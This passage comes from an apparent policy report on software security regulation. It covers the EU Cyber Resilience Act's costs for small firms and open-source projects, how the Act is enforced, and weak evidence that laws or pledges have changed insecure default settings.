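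Governments can also set conditions as customers. From 2022, US policy required federal agencies to have software suppliers sign statements that the suppliers followed secure development practices. The statements mostly concerned how a company developed its software, so a supplier could sign one and still ship a product with a weak default. The White House budget office withdrew this government-wide requirement in January 2026 and let each agency decide what to ask for. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act requires governments buying products it covers to consider whether those products meet its security requirements.

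### The cost to small firms and open-source projects

A large software company can hire people to write risk assessments, but a firm with six employees may have to take a developer off the product to write one. ENISA worked with small firms in summer 2026 and found that more of them knew about the Cyber Resilience Act than could comply with it, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. The risk assessment and the bill of materials were especially difficult.

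The EU has made some allowances. The Commission's guidance contains 67 practical examples written mainly for smaller companies, and the Act provides a simplified documentation form. Micro and small enterprises can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they still have to meet the other deadlines. In the Law Society Gazette's *EU guides firms on cyber-resilience law*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen says the guidance will help companies avoid "unnecessary burden and legal uncertainty". It should reduce the uncertainty, but companies will still have to complete the paperwork.

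Open-source developers objected strongly to earlier drafts of the Act. *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem* argued that informal projects that give their software away have no budget for a regulatory department, while commercial vendors profit from the projects' work. It proposed requiring these vendors to invest in the security of the open-source components they use. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes a related fear, that the risk of liability for what others do with their code could discourage people from contributing.

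The final Act addresses much of this. The European Commission confirms that the Act doesn't apply to people who contribute code to open-source projects they aren't responsible for. Vendors must share their fixes with a component's maintainers, but the Act doesn't make them pay for the component's upkeep. It allows voluntary security certification of open-source software, which vendors can fund. Heise's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that a working group that includes Microsoft, Siemens, Red Hat and Bosch devoted its first white paper to open questions about the steward role.

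Another risk is that companies will write good documentation for poor products. Many manufacturers can assess their own compliance, and without a recognised standard it will be hard to prove that a particular default is unsafe. Under the Act, authorities can demand the risk assessment, order a manufacturer to correct or withdraw a product, and impose fines for the most serious breaches of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Whether these powers work will depend on how many products the authorities have the staff to examine.

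### Evidence that rules and pledges change defaults

None of the AI suppliers' changes to default settings can be clearly attributed to a law. PyTorch, the MCP kits and Ray all made their changes before the EU's rule on defaults takes effect. The suppliers may have been preparing for the rule, but known flaws and attacks are enough to explain the changes.

The evidence for pledges is similarly weak. Amazon's cloud business began requiring multi-factor login for its most powerful customer accounts soon after signing CISA's pledge in May 2024, but it had announced that plan in October 2023, before the pledge existed. There is a better example of a vendor responding to pressure from a major customer. In 2023, after hackers had read US government emails held by Microsoft, the company worked with CISA and agreed to give more customers detailed security logs at no extra charge.

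In 2018 Britain published a voluntary code for internet-connected consumer devices, and its first rule was not to give every device the same password. The government later decided that too few manufacturers were following the code, and made this rule law from April 2024. Inspectors can check it by comparing the passwords on two new devices. The Cyber Resilience Act's requirement covers far more products but is much vaguer, so inspectors will have to judge each case.

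The Commission's first evaluation of the Act is due by 11 December 2030. Researchers could get earlier evidence of its effect by scanning for open model servers before and after December 2027 and comparing newly installed versions with old ones.
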